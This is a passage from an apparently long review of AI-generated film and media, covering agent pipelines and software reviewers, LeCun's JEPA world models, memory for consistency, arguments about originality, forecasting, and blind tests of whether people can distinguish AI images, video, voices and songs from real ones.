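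| VOL-Agent with 3D software | 4.15 |

Three pipelines that had won in their own evaluations did little or no better than the generator they ran on, used alone. ViMax tied with MiniMax-H3 alone, even on ViMax's own set of stories. Replacing the generator with a stronger one helped more than adding any of the earlier pipelines.

Perhaps each team tuned its pipeline to its own test, in which case VOL-Agent's lead may also shrink when someone else measures it. Or newer generators may already do what the pipelines were built to add, which would support the case for scaling, at least for short stories. Huang and colleagues expect something similar from stronger models, and suggest that pipelines concentrate on long-term memory instead of repeating what those models can do by themselves.

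Five evaluators with backgrounds in film production also ranked VOL-Agent above CineCrew, MovieAgent and Co-Director. These experts compared AI pipelines only with each other.

*Auto-Director* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did include professional work. Ten editors with at least five years' experience made videos from the same footage and instructions as the software, with no time limit. Their videos averaged 4.62 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for Auto-Director and 3.11 for a series of clips from Seedance 2.0. The widest gap was in composition, and Chen and colleagues "claim no parity". But Auto-Director edits existing footage, so the result doesn't show how generated shots compare with filmed ones. The judge was again a model, and it scored the videos from sampled still frames, which are a poor basis for judging the rhythm of the cuts.

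### The arithmetic of checking

If each attempt at a shot has a 95% chance of being faultless, independently of the others, a film of 100 shots made in one attempt each has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of being faultless. If a perfect reviewer rejects faulty shots and allows up to three attempts at each, a shot fails only when all three attempts are faulty, which happens once in 8,000 shots. The film is then faultless 99% of the time and needs only about 105 attempts in total.

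Real reviewers miss things. Let p be the chance that a take is faultless and m the share of faults that the reviewer misses. The reviewer rejects a take with probability r = (1 − p)(1 − m), assuming that good takes always pass. The chance of ending up with a faultless shot is

q = p · (1 + r + r²)

and the chance of a faultless film is q^100.

| Reviewer | Chance of a faultless 100-shot film |
|---|---|
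| none, or one who rejects takes at random | 0.6% |
| catches half the faults | 7% |
| catches 90% | 59% |
| catches 98% | 89% |
| catches all | 99% |

When the reviewer catches half the faults, their judgement is the bottleneck, and more attempts hardly help. The figure stays at 7% even with unlimited attempts, because the remaining faults are in shots the reviewer has already approved.

Memory makes the reviewer's job easier. A character who appears in 40 shots has 780 pairs of shots in which the face could fail to match, but comparing each shot with one approved picture takes only 40 checks.

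The assumption of independence favors pipelines, though. Huang and colleagues describe a video generator that, given a picture of someone on a treadmill, made the person run off it. If 95 of a film's 100 shots always work and five never do, the average success rate is still 95%, but retrying will never finish the film. The pipeline has to change its request. Auto-Director does something similar when it can't find suitable footage for a scene and sends the script back for revision.

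### How good the software reviewers are

*Artifact-Bench* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 leading models that can process video. The models had to tell real videos from AI-generated ones, choose the more realistic of two AI videos, and pick out a video's faults from six options. On the harder material, many scored close to chance and some scored below it. Their judgements also often disagreed with people's. The test dates from May, so newer models may do better, but a reviewer that scores near chance adds almost nothing in the table above.

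ViMax shows that weak selection can make a video less consistent. Its software judge picks the best of several keyframes for each shot. Increasing the number of candidates from two to three lowered the consistency score from 0.557 to 0.504, worse than with no selection at all. Huang and colleagues suggest that extra plausible candidates add noise to the choice. A keyframe can match its own shot's description very well and still show a slightly different face from the previous keyframe.

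Software critics seem more useful when they explain what is wrong. In a test by Yang and colleagues, choosing the best of six takes raised the average score only from 3.98 to 4.01. One round of specific criticism, followed by a rewritten prompt and a new take, raised it to 4.16. This supports the idea of a pipeline that repairs shots, although another model scored the takes.

### Directing through code and 3D software

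In late 2026 a second route emerged, in which a general-purpose model writes code or operates creative software instead of generating pixels. A November column on DoNews describes people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to make promotional videos. Claude writes the animation code, finds material, adds a voice and assembles the result, in one case for about $2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can operate the 3D program Blender and the game engine Unreal Engine. Given one open-ended instruction, it made a YouTube video about its own release, handling the research, script, cloned voice, digital presenter, editing and music.

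The main advantage is control. To change a colour or a camera move, the user edits a few lines of code, and the rest of the scene stays the same. Regenerating a clip could fix one fault and introduce another. Code also makes some checks trivial. For example, a program can compare the text on a shop sign with the script, because the code stores that text as letters. But the results are less realistic, and a convincing actor is much harder to write in code than a moving chart. According to the column, the method is most popular for motion graphics, explanatory videos and small games.

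VOL-Agent's best version combines the two routes. A language model builds each scene in Blender with plain, clay-like figures and sets their movements and the camera. The video generator uses this rough animation as a guide and fills in faces, clothes and light. The furniture stays in the same place between shots because Blender stores its position as numbers. This step raised VOL-Agent's score from 3.75 to 4.15, about the same gain MiniMax-H3 would have made by switching to the stronger generator.

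### Inherited faults and inherited taste

Critics object that a pipeline can be no better than its parts. If the generator can't produce subtle acting, the film won't have any, and if the reviewer scores glossy light highly, every shot will be glossy. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 systems that build and revise works this way. It warns that a reviewer may add little independent evidence if it shares the generator's preferences or blind spots.

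Defenders can reply that a finished film depends on its best takes, so the average take doesn't matter. Human directors also choose among takes, and many can't act themselves. Suppose one take in a thousand contains a performance an expert would admire. At MAGI-2's price of 15 yuan a clip, a thousand takes would cost 15,000 yuan, which a studio could afford for an important shot.

That take is hard to find. A reviewer who always recognises it, but also mistakes 1% of the ordinary takes for excellent ones, will pick out about eleven takes, ten of them ordinary. Finding excellent work therefore requires a much more discriminating reviewer than removing obvious faults does. The reply works only if software can learn that kind of taste, and the best evidence on whether training can teach it comes from writing.

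### Is a pipeline a new paradigm?

Wang and colleagues do call this way of working a paradigm. Their definition requires a system to keep track of the unfinished work and use at least one observation of it to change what happens next. Software that writes a script, generates every clip and joins them would qualify only if it also checked the work along the way and acted on what it found, for example by repairing a faulty shot. The definition concerns how the system controls the process, regardless of which models it uses.

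People who think AI-generated media needs a new paradigm usually mean a change inside the models. A pipeline that combines today's generators doesn't require that change. If such a pipeline produced a superb film, it would show that those people were wrong about what was missing.

Some systems are hard to classify as either assembling existing models or changing them. VOL-Agent saves successful corrections and consults them when a similar fault appears, so it improves with experience, but its generator's parameters stay the same. JD did change its generator, by training it to use pictures and voices from earlier shots. Ordinary pipelines can already pass reference pictures to a generator, so this looks more like an improvement to an existing ability than a new one. Running the Director Agent with a generator that lacks JD's memory training would show how much that training contributed.

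## The case that a new paradigm is needed

People who think the models themselves have to change disagree about what is wrong with them. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects to what the models predict. Others object that the models keep no lasting record of characters, places and events. Still others object to imitation itself, arguing that a model trained to copy existing work will produce typical work, whatever its size or memory.

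### Why LeCun would stop predicting pixels

LeCun left Meta to build world models at a start-up, AMI, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). In September 2026, he closed a keynote at ECCV, a computer-vision conference, by advising the audience to give up on generative models. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited text of the talk, explains his objection using the example of a camera pointed at the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether someone walks in, and the current frame contains no information about that.

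Nobody can accurately predict the ripples on a pond or the movement of leaves in the wind, at least not for long or without enormous resources. A model that has to account for every pixel still uses capacity on them. If two actors exchange a glance in front of a hedge, the leaves fill far more of the frame than the eyes do. The leaves can therefore account for most of the training error, even though the scene is about the glance. LeCun (2022) gives the full argument in a position paper.

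LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the missing part of a video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version at Meta as follows:

1. The program cuts a clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, lists of numbers that serve as their abstract representation.
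3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the vectors of the hidden patches.
4. A copy of the encoder, whose parameters are a running average of the original's, processes the complete clip and supplies the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the difference between prediction and target.

In symbols, training minimises

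‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its averaged copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The letters sg (stop-gradient) mean that training treats the targets as fixed. No step produces a pixel.

A vector that leaves out the leaves is easier to predict, so training favours it. But the easiest vector of all to predict is one that never changes, whatever the clip shows. This failure is called collapse, and the averaged copy and the stop-gradient are there to prevent it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced both with a penalty:

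L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted vector for the next frame, z is the actual one and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SIGReg projects a batch of vectors Z onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a bell curve. Identical vectors have no spread in any direction, so the penalty is large.

Some unpredictable things matter too much to leave out, such as whether a car approaching a fork in the road will turn left or right. LeCun's design represents the turn with a variable, and changing that variable gives a different prediction. LeCun also proposes stacking JEPAs, with the upper levels predicting further ahead in less detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a cook making crêpes. The upper level predicts that the cook will mix batter, fry it and flip the crêpe, while the lower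 level predicts the path of the cook's hands over the next moment. Stacking is the part of the proposal most relevant to film, because a plot is also a long-range prediction that leaves out most of the detail.

### What JEPA can do so far

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of internet video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories should pick up and place objects. *LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, matched or beat V-JEPA 2's recognition accuracy with 5.6 to 20.8 times less training compute when both methods used the same data. Its encoder processes only 5% of the patches in each clip. In one experiment, discarding the other 95% raised accuracy on an image-recognition test from 33.9% to 47.6%, which supports LeCun's claim that a model can ignore most of the detail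 in a video and still learn what it shows.

The newest results are for planning. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports success on 89.7% of tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On tasks that need many steps, success rose from 10.9% to 46.2%.

These tests all measure recognition or control, and none of the systems generates pictures or film. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) files JEPA under "World Models without Generation", and LeCun concedes in his 2022 paper that with JEPA "we lose the ability to generate outputs". His criticism of OpenAI's Sora in early 2024 was also narrower than the keynote advice. According to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*, he objected to pixel prediction as a way to model the world for recognition, planning or action. Unlike a robot that has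 to predict where a ball will land, a film-maker only needs leaves that look right, and a diffusion model can supply them by picking one plausible arrangement at random.

Today's generators also work on compressed video rather than directly on pixels. But engineers train the compression network to restore the original picture, so the compressed version still has to contain the leaves. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites a study of video models' internal representations, which found that training on prediction, not reconstruction, makes them informative about actions. A generator might therefore benefit from a JEPA alongside it.

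Researchers have tried this. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a method in which V-JEPA 2 processes the start of a generated clip and predicts the representation of the rest. The clip scores well if the prediction is close to what the generator made. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, used such a score to guide MAGI-1, the predecessor of MAGI-2, and improved the physical plausibility of its videos by about 6%. Used this way, JEPA adds another review step to a production pipeline. That step may be biased against drama, because a score that rewards predictability could penalise a magic trick or a sudden slap.

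Language models could also do the work of the upper levels of LeCun's stack, since a screenplay is already an abstract description of a film and they can write one before any video exists. LeCun doubts that training on text can teach a model enough about the world. He calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes of data by sight, roughly as much as all the public text on the internet. If he is right, a language model may plan scenes that read well but make no physical sense. That doesn't mean the planner has to be a JEPA, since developers already train language models on images and video.

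### A lasting record of people, places and events

Suppose a character pockets a letter in the tenth minute of a film and reads it aloud in the eightieth. No frame in between shows the letter. A generator that works from the last ten seconds has access to about 0.2% of a 90-minute film. Even a generator that could process every earlier frame would have to work out again, for each new shot, who has the letter and who knows about it. Continuity notes recording those facts would fit on a few pages, while the film, at the compression typical of open models, is about 270 million patches.

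This is the strongest argument for an explicit state, a stored description of the situation that the model updates as the story goes on. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit models of the world built from symbols, much like those notes. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between generating a longer video and having a consistent state, which a model shows by keeping objects the same and in the right places.

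Most work on this problem concerns interactive world models, which generate new views as a user moves through a scene. The user can turn around at any time, and if the model has no memory, they will soon find that the scene behind them has changed. Researchers test for this by moving the camera away from something and back.

*Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models* (2026) divides the remedies into explicit and implicit memory. Explicit memory stores past frames or builds a 3D reconstruction. *GSExplorer* (2026), for example, represents a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs in space. After the model generates a short stretch of video, GSExplorer estimates where the camera was, filters out parts that conflict with the existing scene and adds the rest. It then uses a view of the scene from the next camera position to guide the next stretch. *Persistent Planar Memory for Video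 World Models* (2026) uses flat surfaces, which take up far less memory than blobs.

A 3D record can drift too. *GSExplorer* warns that if the camera in a generated clip strays from its intended path, a program that assumes the camera followed that path will put the new walls in slightly the wrong place. *DecMem* (2026) argues more broadly that such errors accumulate and reduce the consistency that the record was supposed to protect. According to *WorldCrafter* (2026), tying the picture too closely to stored views can also restrict movement, which is a serious drawback for a film about people.

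Implicit memory is a learned summary. *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory* trains a network to compress past frames and to predict the scene's shape from earlier camera positions. A separate 3D model, used only during training, provides the correct answers. *WorldCrafter* reads a fixed number of tokens from its summary, so the generator's input doesn't grow with the length of the video.

The best of these systems produce impressive short videos. World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, released Atlas in September. According to *Atlas* (2026), the model assigns each image a position in 3D space and can generate a minute of 1440p video along a camera path designed by a person. *AgiWorld* (2026) adds a planning agent that designs a world and a journey through it, and revises the design as the video grows. It requires the journey to be "one continuous story rather than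 a series of unrelated views". But it is much easier to keep a room consistent when the camera returns after a minute than to keep a letter in the right pocket for seventy minutes. The tests mostly measure places and provide little evidence about plots.

### Is memory a new paradigm or an extra part?

*Learning to Retrieve* (2026) trains existing video models to use their own internal state as memory, without storing frames or a 3D scene, and reports that this made videos from several base models more consistent. Atlas combines diffusion and autoregression in a transformer, and World Labs expects it to keep improving with more compute. Both look more like additions to current methods than replacements for them. A²RD's pipeline keeps a written record of events, and JD's stores approved pictures of each character. A language model that updates a list of who has the letter may be the kind of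 hybrid that Marcus recommended.

Believers in a new paradigm can reply that a written record contains only the details the planner included. If a generator gives a mug a chipped rim in one shot, the planner may not record the chip, and the mug will be whole in the next. Reference pictures help with objects that someone chose to save, but a memory inside the generator might keep the chip without anyone having to notice it. Whether current methods lack a necessary ability depends on how many such details experts catch. A better reviewer could also add the chip to the record after the first shot. For now, there is a much stronger case that films need memory than that a new paradigm is needed to provide it.

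### The argument from imitation

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang makes the best-known version of the argument about creative work. In his New Yorker essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (Chiang, 2024), he argues that art results from a great many choices. A 10,000-word story involves roughly 10,000 choices, and a hundred-word prompt settles about a hundred of them, so the model has to make the rest. If it averages other writers' choices, the story is bland, and if it copies one writer's style, the story is derivative.

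Marcus has long described the output of language models as pastiche, and O'Reilly's *Creativity Isn’t Just Remixing* argues that great artists add something that no mixture of earlier styles contains. In Beautiful Minds' *Why AI Can't Be Creative Yet*, Anthropic's Claude became more predictable when asked for more and more creative sentences. When asked for the most creative sentence in human history, it wrote about the cosmos, loneliness and love, addressing an intimate "you". This was one conversation with one model, and many people would also write pompously if given that instruction. But the result fits the claim that a model's idea of originality comes from text that people have already called profound.

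The word "average" is misleading, though, because training rewards a model for matching the whole range of human work, including the rare parts. A perfect imitator of novelists would write a masterpiece as often as novelists do. Some of the blandness comes from settings that engineers can change, such as strong guidance, and from post-training on what most raters like.

A common form of post-training shows what is really in dispute. It raises the ratings of a model's works while limiting how far the model moves from its original distribution p(x). The ideal result is

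p′(x) = p(x) · e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the rating of a work x, β sets how strongly the method resists change, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ratings can only multiply probabilities that are already there. If one work in a million has some original quality and the bonus makes such works a thousand times likelier, they will make up about one in a thousand. But the system that assigns the bonus has to recognise them. Had raters judged 100,000 works, there would be only about a 10% chance that they had seen even one.

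Go is the best example of a system producing something new by learning from something other than human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with a move that it estimated a human would choose once in 10,000 times. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became much stronger. If imitation limits art in the same way, a model may have to learn from how people respond to its work.

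The rules of Go determine who wins, however, and a program can play millions of games in a few days. A film takes an audience two hours to judge, and its reputation may take decades to settle. Artists also keep learning from what happens to them, while the parameters of most models stay fixed after training. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts when its surroundings don't match its predictions, for example because an object is lighter than expected. It was designed for robots, and learning an object's weight is very different from learning to recognize that a scene is sentimental.

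### Does passing a test require originality?

Most professional work isn't very original either. The O'Reilly article quotes the composer Arne Eigenfeldt, who says that the music industry has been driven by "style-replicating processes for decades". A judge has no reason to suspect an AI song that is as derivative as the professional songs beside it. Sarkar (2023) also argues that originality belongs to the process of making a work and can't be defined as a property of the finished object. If so, a judge in a blind test has only indirect evidence of originality.

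The argument from imitation is therefore weakest when applied to the expert-indistinguishable milestone, if the human works are ordinary professional ones. It is stronger if the human works are prize-winners, or if judges see many works from one model and can notice how alike they are. It applies most directly to milestones such as a Pulitzer-calibre novel, where a jury may be looking for something new.

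Chiang's version is also aimed at short prompts. He praises the film-maker Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to get 20 for an exhibition. Miller made his choices by rejecting about 5,000 images for each one he kept. A person curated that work, so Chiang's argument does little to rule out great AI-generated art with a person in charge.

### Needing a new paradigm is different from expecting a late date

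A forecaster's date depends on more than whether a new paradigm is needed. If q is the probability that one is, then

P(by 2030) = q · P(by 2030 | needed) + (1 − q) · P(by 2030 | not needed)

Someone who thinks a new paradigm is probably needed can still expect success sooner than someone who thinks it probably isn't. For example, a person who is 80% sure that one is needed, and gives a 50% chance of success by 2030 if it is and 75% if it isn't, should put the overall chance at 55%. A person who thinks it only 20% likely that one is needed, but gives chances of 10% and 40% in the same two cases, should put it at 34%.

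Marcus's bet with Brundage also wouldn't settle whether current methods are enough. If AI can't write a Pulitzer-calibre book by the end of 2027, current methods may be wrong or may just need more time. If a system with a radically new design writes one by then, Marcus loses that task, even though the people who said something new was needed were right.

If AI speeds up AI research, people who think a new paradigm is needed have good reason to expect an early date for indistinguishable AI-generated media. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work.

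A share of the work is different from a speed-up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

With f at 26%, even instant AI work would make the project only 1.35 times faster. With f at 90% and s at 10, it would be about 5.3 times faster. So the rapid rise in f since February matters more than its level in August, if the rise continues.

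Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will match human experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

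Diffusion, for example, took seven years to get from a research proposal in 2015 to the public, through popular image generators, in 2022. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to about 17 months. But if half of the time went on waiting for hardware and data, which AI researchers can't speed up as easily, the total would still be more than four years.

The speed-up may also differ between the three proposals. A program can check whether a face or a room stays the same, so AI researchers could try thousands of memory designs without human judges. JEPA's tests are also automatic. A learning signal for great films is harder to develop this way because people have to watch the results, so mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, is a poor guide to how quickly such a signal will be developed. It is reasonable to expect the missing piece within a few years if it is memory, but less so if it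 is taste.

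## Whether experts can tell: images, short video, voices and songs

A generator needs no lasting memory to make a photograph or a five-second clip, because a photograph has no plot to follow and a face has little time to change in five seconds. If AI has reached the expert milestone anywhere, it is therefore most likely in short works. But most judges in blind tests of short works have been laypeople. The main exception is art, where thousands of professionals took part in two tests in 2024.

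### Photographs

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 website visitors which of 20 photographs of men and women were real. They were right 54% of the time. The real photographs came from a large web collection, and Midjourney v7 generated the others from captions in the same collection. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, because many still looked artificial. The 54% was therefore measured with hand-picked AI photographs, though Pavão points out that people usually select the ones they post online too.

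Despite the paper's title, the users identified AI images slightly better than chance. Their accuracy averaged 53.8% over 233 sessions, which is too far above 50% to be luck given the standard error of about 0.9 points. The result would also narrowly fail a test of equivalence to 50% with a 5-point margin. Accuracy varied widely between individual images, from 26% to 87%.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, did no selecting. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind that people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each one, and six generators each made one image from the description. The 136 lay participants were right about 65% of the time, but their success depended heavily on the generator:

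| Generator | AI images caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93% | 1.84 |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83% | 1.32 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62% | 0.68 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 53% | 0.43 |
| Flux-2-Max | 51% | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 0.33 |

Tan and colleagues describe the results for the two strongest generators as indistinguishable from chance. But participants called only 36% of the real photographs synthetic, so they could still spot Gemini-3-Pro-Image's pictures slightly better than chance. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.33 would be right about 56% of the time. The strongest generator's first attempts were nearly as hard to spot as Pavão's hand-picked portraits, though the subjects were very different.

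The two studies differ on whether a longer look helps. Pavão's users did better when they took more time, whereas accuracy in the other study fell from 72% among the fastest fifth of answers to 61% among the slowest. Neither study assigned viewing times, so a slow answer could come from a careful judge or a difficult image. Tan and colleagues also showed the images at most 450 pixels high and disabled zooming, which a professional photographer would probably want to use.

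There is little evidence on whether professional experience helps with photographs. Ramos's review includes a 2025 study by Högemann and colleagues, in which 104 adults judged photorealistic landscapes, buildings and interiors. They caught 64% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from the model FLUX.1-dev. Neither working in media nor experience editing images had a significant effect. But a study of this size could easily miss a modest advantage, and people who work in media aren't necessarily photographers.

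### Art and professional artists

In late 2024 Scott Alexander asked blog readers to sort 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, in styles from Renaissance painting to digital art. Hobbyists and others who make AI art supplied most of the AI pictures. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Alexander rejected AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided human works that were obviously made by people. About 11,000 people took part and sorted an average of 61% of the pictures correctly. Professional artists scored 66%, and those who hated AI art scored 68%.

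*Organic or Diffused* (2024) describes a test that used AI images with much less human selection. Fifty-three artists contributed 280 works in seven styles. Software wrote captions for some of these works, and five generators, including Midjourney 6 and DALL-E 3, made 350 images from the captions. Judges could answer "unsure", and the researchers discarded answers about pictures the judge had seen before. Crowdworkers were right about 59% of the time, and 3,803 professional artists were right about 75% of the time. Thirteen well-known artists, chosen for their experience in identifying AI images, reached about 83%.

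Lay judges did about equally well in both tests, with a d′ of roughly 0.5. Professional artists had a d′ of about 0.8 on Alexander's pictures and 1.35 on the less selected ones. One explanation is that choosing the best AI pictures removes faults that artists would notice but lay people would miss. The tests also differed in other ways, including how artists were recruited, so the comparison is only suggestive.

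An artist friend of Alexander's gave an example of such a fault from a popular AI picture of a ruined gateway, which had ornaments that didn't resemble anything, matching discs of different sizes, and a heavy lintel over one side of the gate but not the other. The friend said that human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be, but the AI picture had plenty of sharp detail that made no sense.

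Some people may be far better at this than the average professional. Five of Alexander's participants got 49 of the 50 pictures right. Someone who is right 80% of the time would score that high only about once in 5,000 attempts, so luck probably doesn't explain all five scores. But people took the test at home, and some may have recognised pictures or read about the answers first.

Both tests show that 2024's generators had not reached the expert milestone for art, but the tests are too old to show how close today's generators are.

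### When people like a picture, they credit a human

Alexander also asked participants to name their favourite picture. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the responses and found that people judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, compared with 55% when other participants judged the same pictures.

Perhaps the people who chose a picture were simply more inclined to answer "human", or perhaps popular pictures look human to everyone. To remove both effects, the researchers fitted the model

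JudgedHuman_ij = β · Favourite_ij + α_i + γ_j + ε_ij

where α_i is person i's general tendency to answer "human", γ_j is how human picture j looks to people in general, and ε_ij is what remains. The coefficient β is the extra chance of a "human" answer when the picture is that person's favourite. It came out at 22 percentage points, and was positive for each of the 50 pictures.

The effect was just as large for AI-made favourites and made them much harder to spot. Participants recognised their own AI-made favourite as AI only 32% of the time, while others recognised the same pictures 54% of the time. The 379 self-described art experts were more accurate overall, at 67%, but no less susceptible to the effect, with a β of 23 points. Hostility to AI art didn't protect people either. Among those with the lowest opinion of it, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did thought a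 person had made it.

The study can't show which judgement influences the other. People may take their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a person made it, or they may enjoy it more once they believe that. Participants named their favourite only after judging all the pictures, so they could have chosen from those they already believed were human. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for poems that people rated before judging their origin, which makes that explanation less likely to be complete.

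Asking people whether a picture was made by a human or an AI partly tests their taste. As AI pictures become more appealing, judges may credit more of them to people even if the visible clues stay the same. The error can also work against human artists. The only human-made Impressionist picture in the test was a village scene by Gauguin, and participants tended to judge it AI-made and the other Impressionist pictures human.

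### Video clips of a few seconds

In January 2026 Runway published *The Turing Reel*, a study of its Gen-4.5 model. The company gave the model the first frame of stock clips showing faces, moving people, animals, nature and cities, and generated one continuation of each, without retries. 1,043 people each judged ten real and ten generated clips, all five seconds long, and were right 57% of the time.

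Runway's headline result, that over 90% of participants couldn't reliably tell the difference, is based on only 9.5% getting at least 15 of the 20 clips right. But 20 clips are too few to reveal a modest ability. If every participant had a 57.1% chance of being right on each clip, only about 8% would reach 15. The 57% figure is more useful, and corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36.

Runway has an obvious interest in a low score, but it made its test stricter by using the generator's first attempt each time, with no human selection. Xue and colleagues screened their clips for realism and still found a higher accuracy, 62.5%. Runway did make the generator's task easier by starting from a real frame, so the model didn't have to invent the person or the lighting.

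Viewers also did better in an independent test using clips of people speaking to a camera or an interviewer. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed muted five-second clips from seven generators to an estimated 118 students, mostly from technical universities. The students caught 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper describes as barely above chance. But they called only 24% of the real clips fake, so their d′ was about 0.77, and their average accuracy across real and generated clips was 64%.

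The paper's supplement applies the right baseline to one generator, the image-to-video version of LTX 2.3. The students called 25.2% of its clips fake, almost the same as the 24% for real footage. The clips were silent, showed a single speaker and began from a real frame. There were only 107 judgements, so the true rate could easily be eight points higher or lower. Even so, this is a large change from 2025, when viewers caught 79% of the image-to-video clips that Sarfraz and colleagues made with an earlier LTX model.

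A higher leaderboard rank didn't make a model harder to spot. Shykula and colleagues list each generator's Elo score from Artificial Analysis. Among the text-to-video versions, Grok Imagine 1.0 had the highest score (1,221), and students caught its clips most often (76.5%). HunyuanVideo 1.5 had the lowest score (1,016), and students caught its clips least often (43%). With only about 100 judgements per generator, the exact order is uncertain, but a gap of 34 percentage points is too large to be noise. Leaderboard voters may favor a vivid, polished look that makes a talking head seem artificial.

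### What sound adds

Tests that use silent clips probably overestimate how convincing generated video is. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, a 2025 study of 1,276 lay people, included 30 videos, each with and without sound. Participants were right 51% of the time on the silent versions and 56% on those with sound. *Real or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that 36 observers who compared clips in pairs reliably identified the synthetic ones.

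The highest accuracy comes from ASMR videos, which rely on soft close-up sounds such as whispering or tapping. In *VideoASMR-Bench* (2025), people reached 87% accuracy with sound and picture together. The sound in these videos has to match every small contact between a finger and an object, and viewers are listening for that match, so they have more to check than in a video of a talking head.

### No test of film professionals

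There appears to be no published blind test in which film or visual-effects professionals tried to identify generated footage. Every accuracy figure for video above comes from lay people or general viewers. This includes the technical students, who know more about computers than most people but are not experts in film.

The nearest evidence concerns editing. In *Prompt-Driven Agentic Video Editing System* (2025), eight experts rated film recaps without knowing whether a person or an AI system had edited them. They rated the AI-edited recaps lower, though the gap was smaller for watchability and fit with the genre than for editing quality. The recaps used existing film footage, so the test measured the system's choice of shots and cuts, not whether experts could detect generated pictures.

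In judging art, professional artists had between one and a half and three times the d′ of lay judges. If film professionals had the same advantage, they would be right on between 61% and 70% of Runway's clips, which would leave the clips well short of expert-indistinguishable. This rough guess could be too low, because effects artists spend years looking for faults in moving images, or too high, because they may have learned to look for different faults from the ones AI makes.

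### Voices

The evidence on voices also comes from lay listeners. Ramos's review includes three studies of AI-generated speech and reports that listeners beat chance in all three. The clearest result came from 36 native Korean speakers, who identified the type of voice correctly in 75% of trials. The other researchers were more pessimistic. Barrington and colleagues, who tested 294 listeners, describe people as "poorly equipped" to identify voice clones. Lavan and colleagues, who tested 50, say that under certain conditions listeners can't accurately tell clones from real recordings. Both conclusions are compatible with beating chance, because 60% accuracy, for example, would be better than chance but of little use to someone answering a suspicious phone call.

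Familiarity with the language seems to help a little. Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* were right about 55% of recordings in languages they spoke fluently and 52% of those in other languages. That study imitated a social media feed, where people may listen less carefully than in a laboratory.

Bengio and colleagues report that listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, a frequently quoted figure. It measures how well a clone copies a particular person's voice, not whether listeners can tell that it is synthetic. A listener might think that a recording sounds like a friend and also notice that it sounds synthetic. Interpreting the 80% also requires knowing how often listeners accept genuine recordings of the same person as a match. If they accept only 85%, the clones match the speaker almost as well as genuine recordings do, but if they accept 99%, there is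 still a clear difference.

An expert test would use phoneticians, voice actors or sound engineers, and it would need longer performances. Reading one sentence naturally is much easier than playing a character through an audiobook, where the same line may need a different delivery in the last chapter than in the first.

### Songs

The best-known listening test of AI songs comes from the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. In November 2025 they reported that 97% of 9,000 people in eight countries failed to tell AI-generated music from human music. Each person heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and apparently had to label all three correctly to pass. If so, 87.5% of people guessing at random would also fail.

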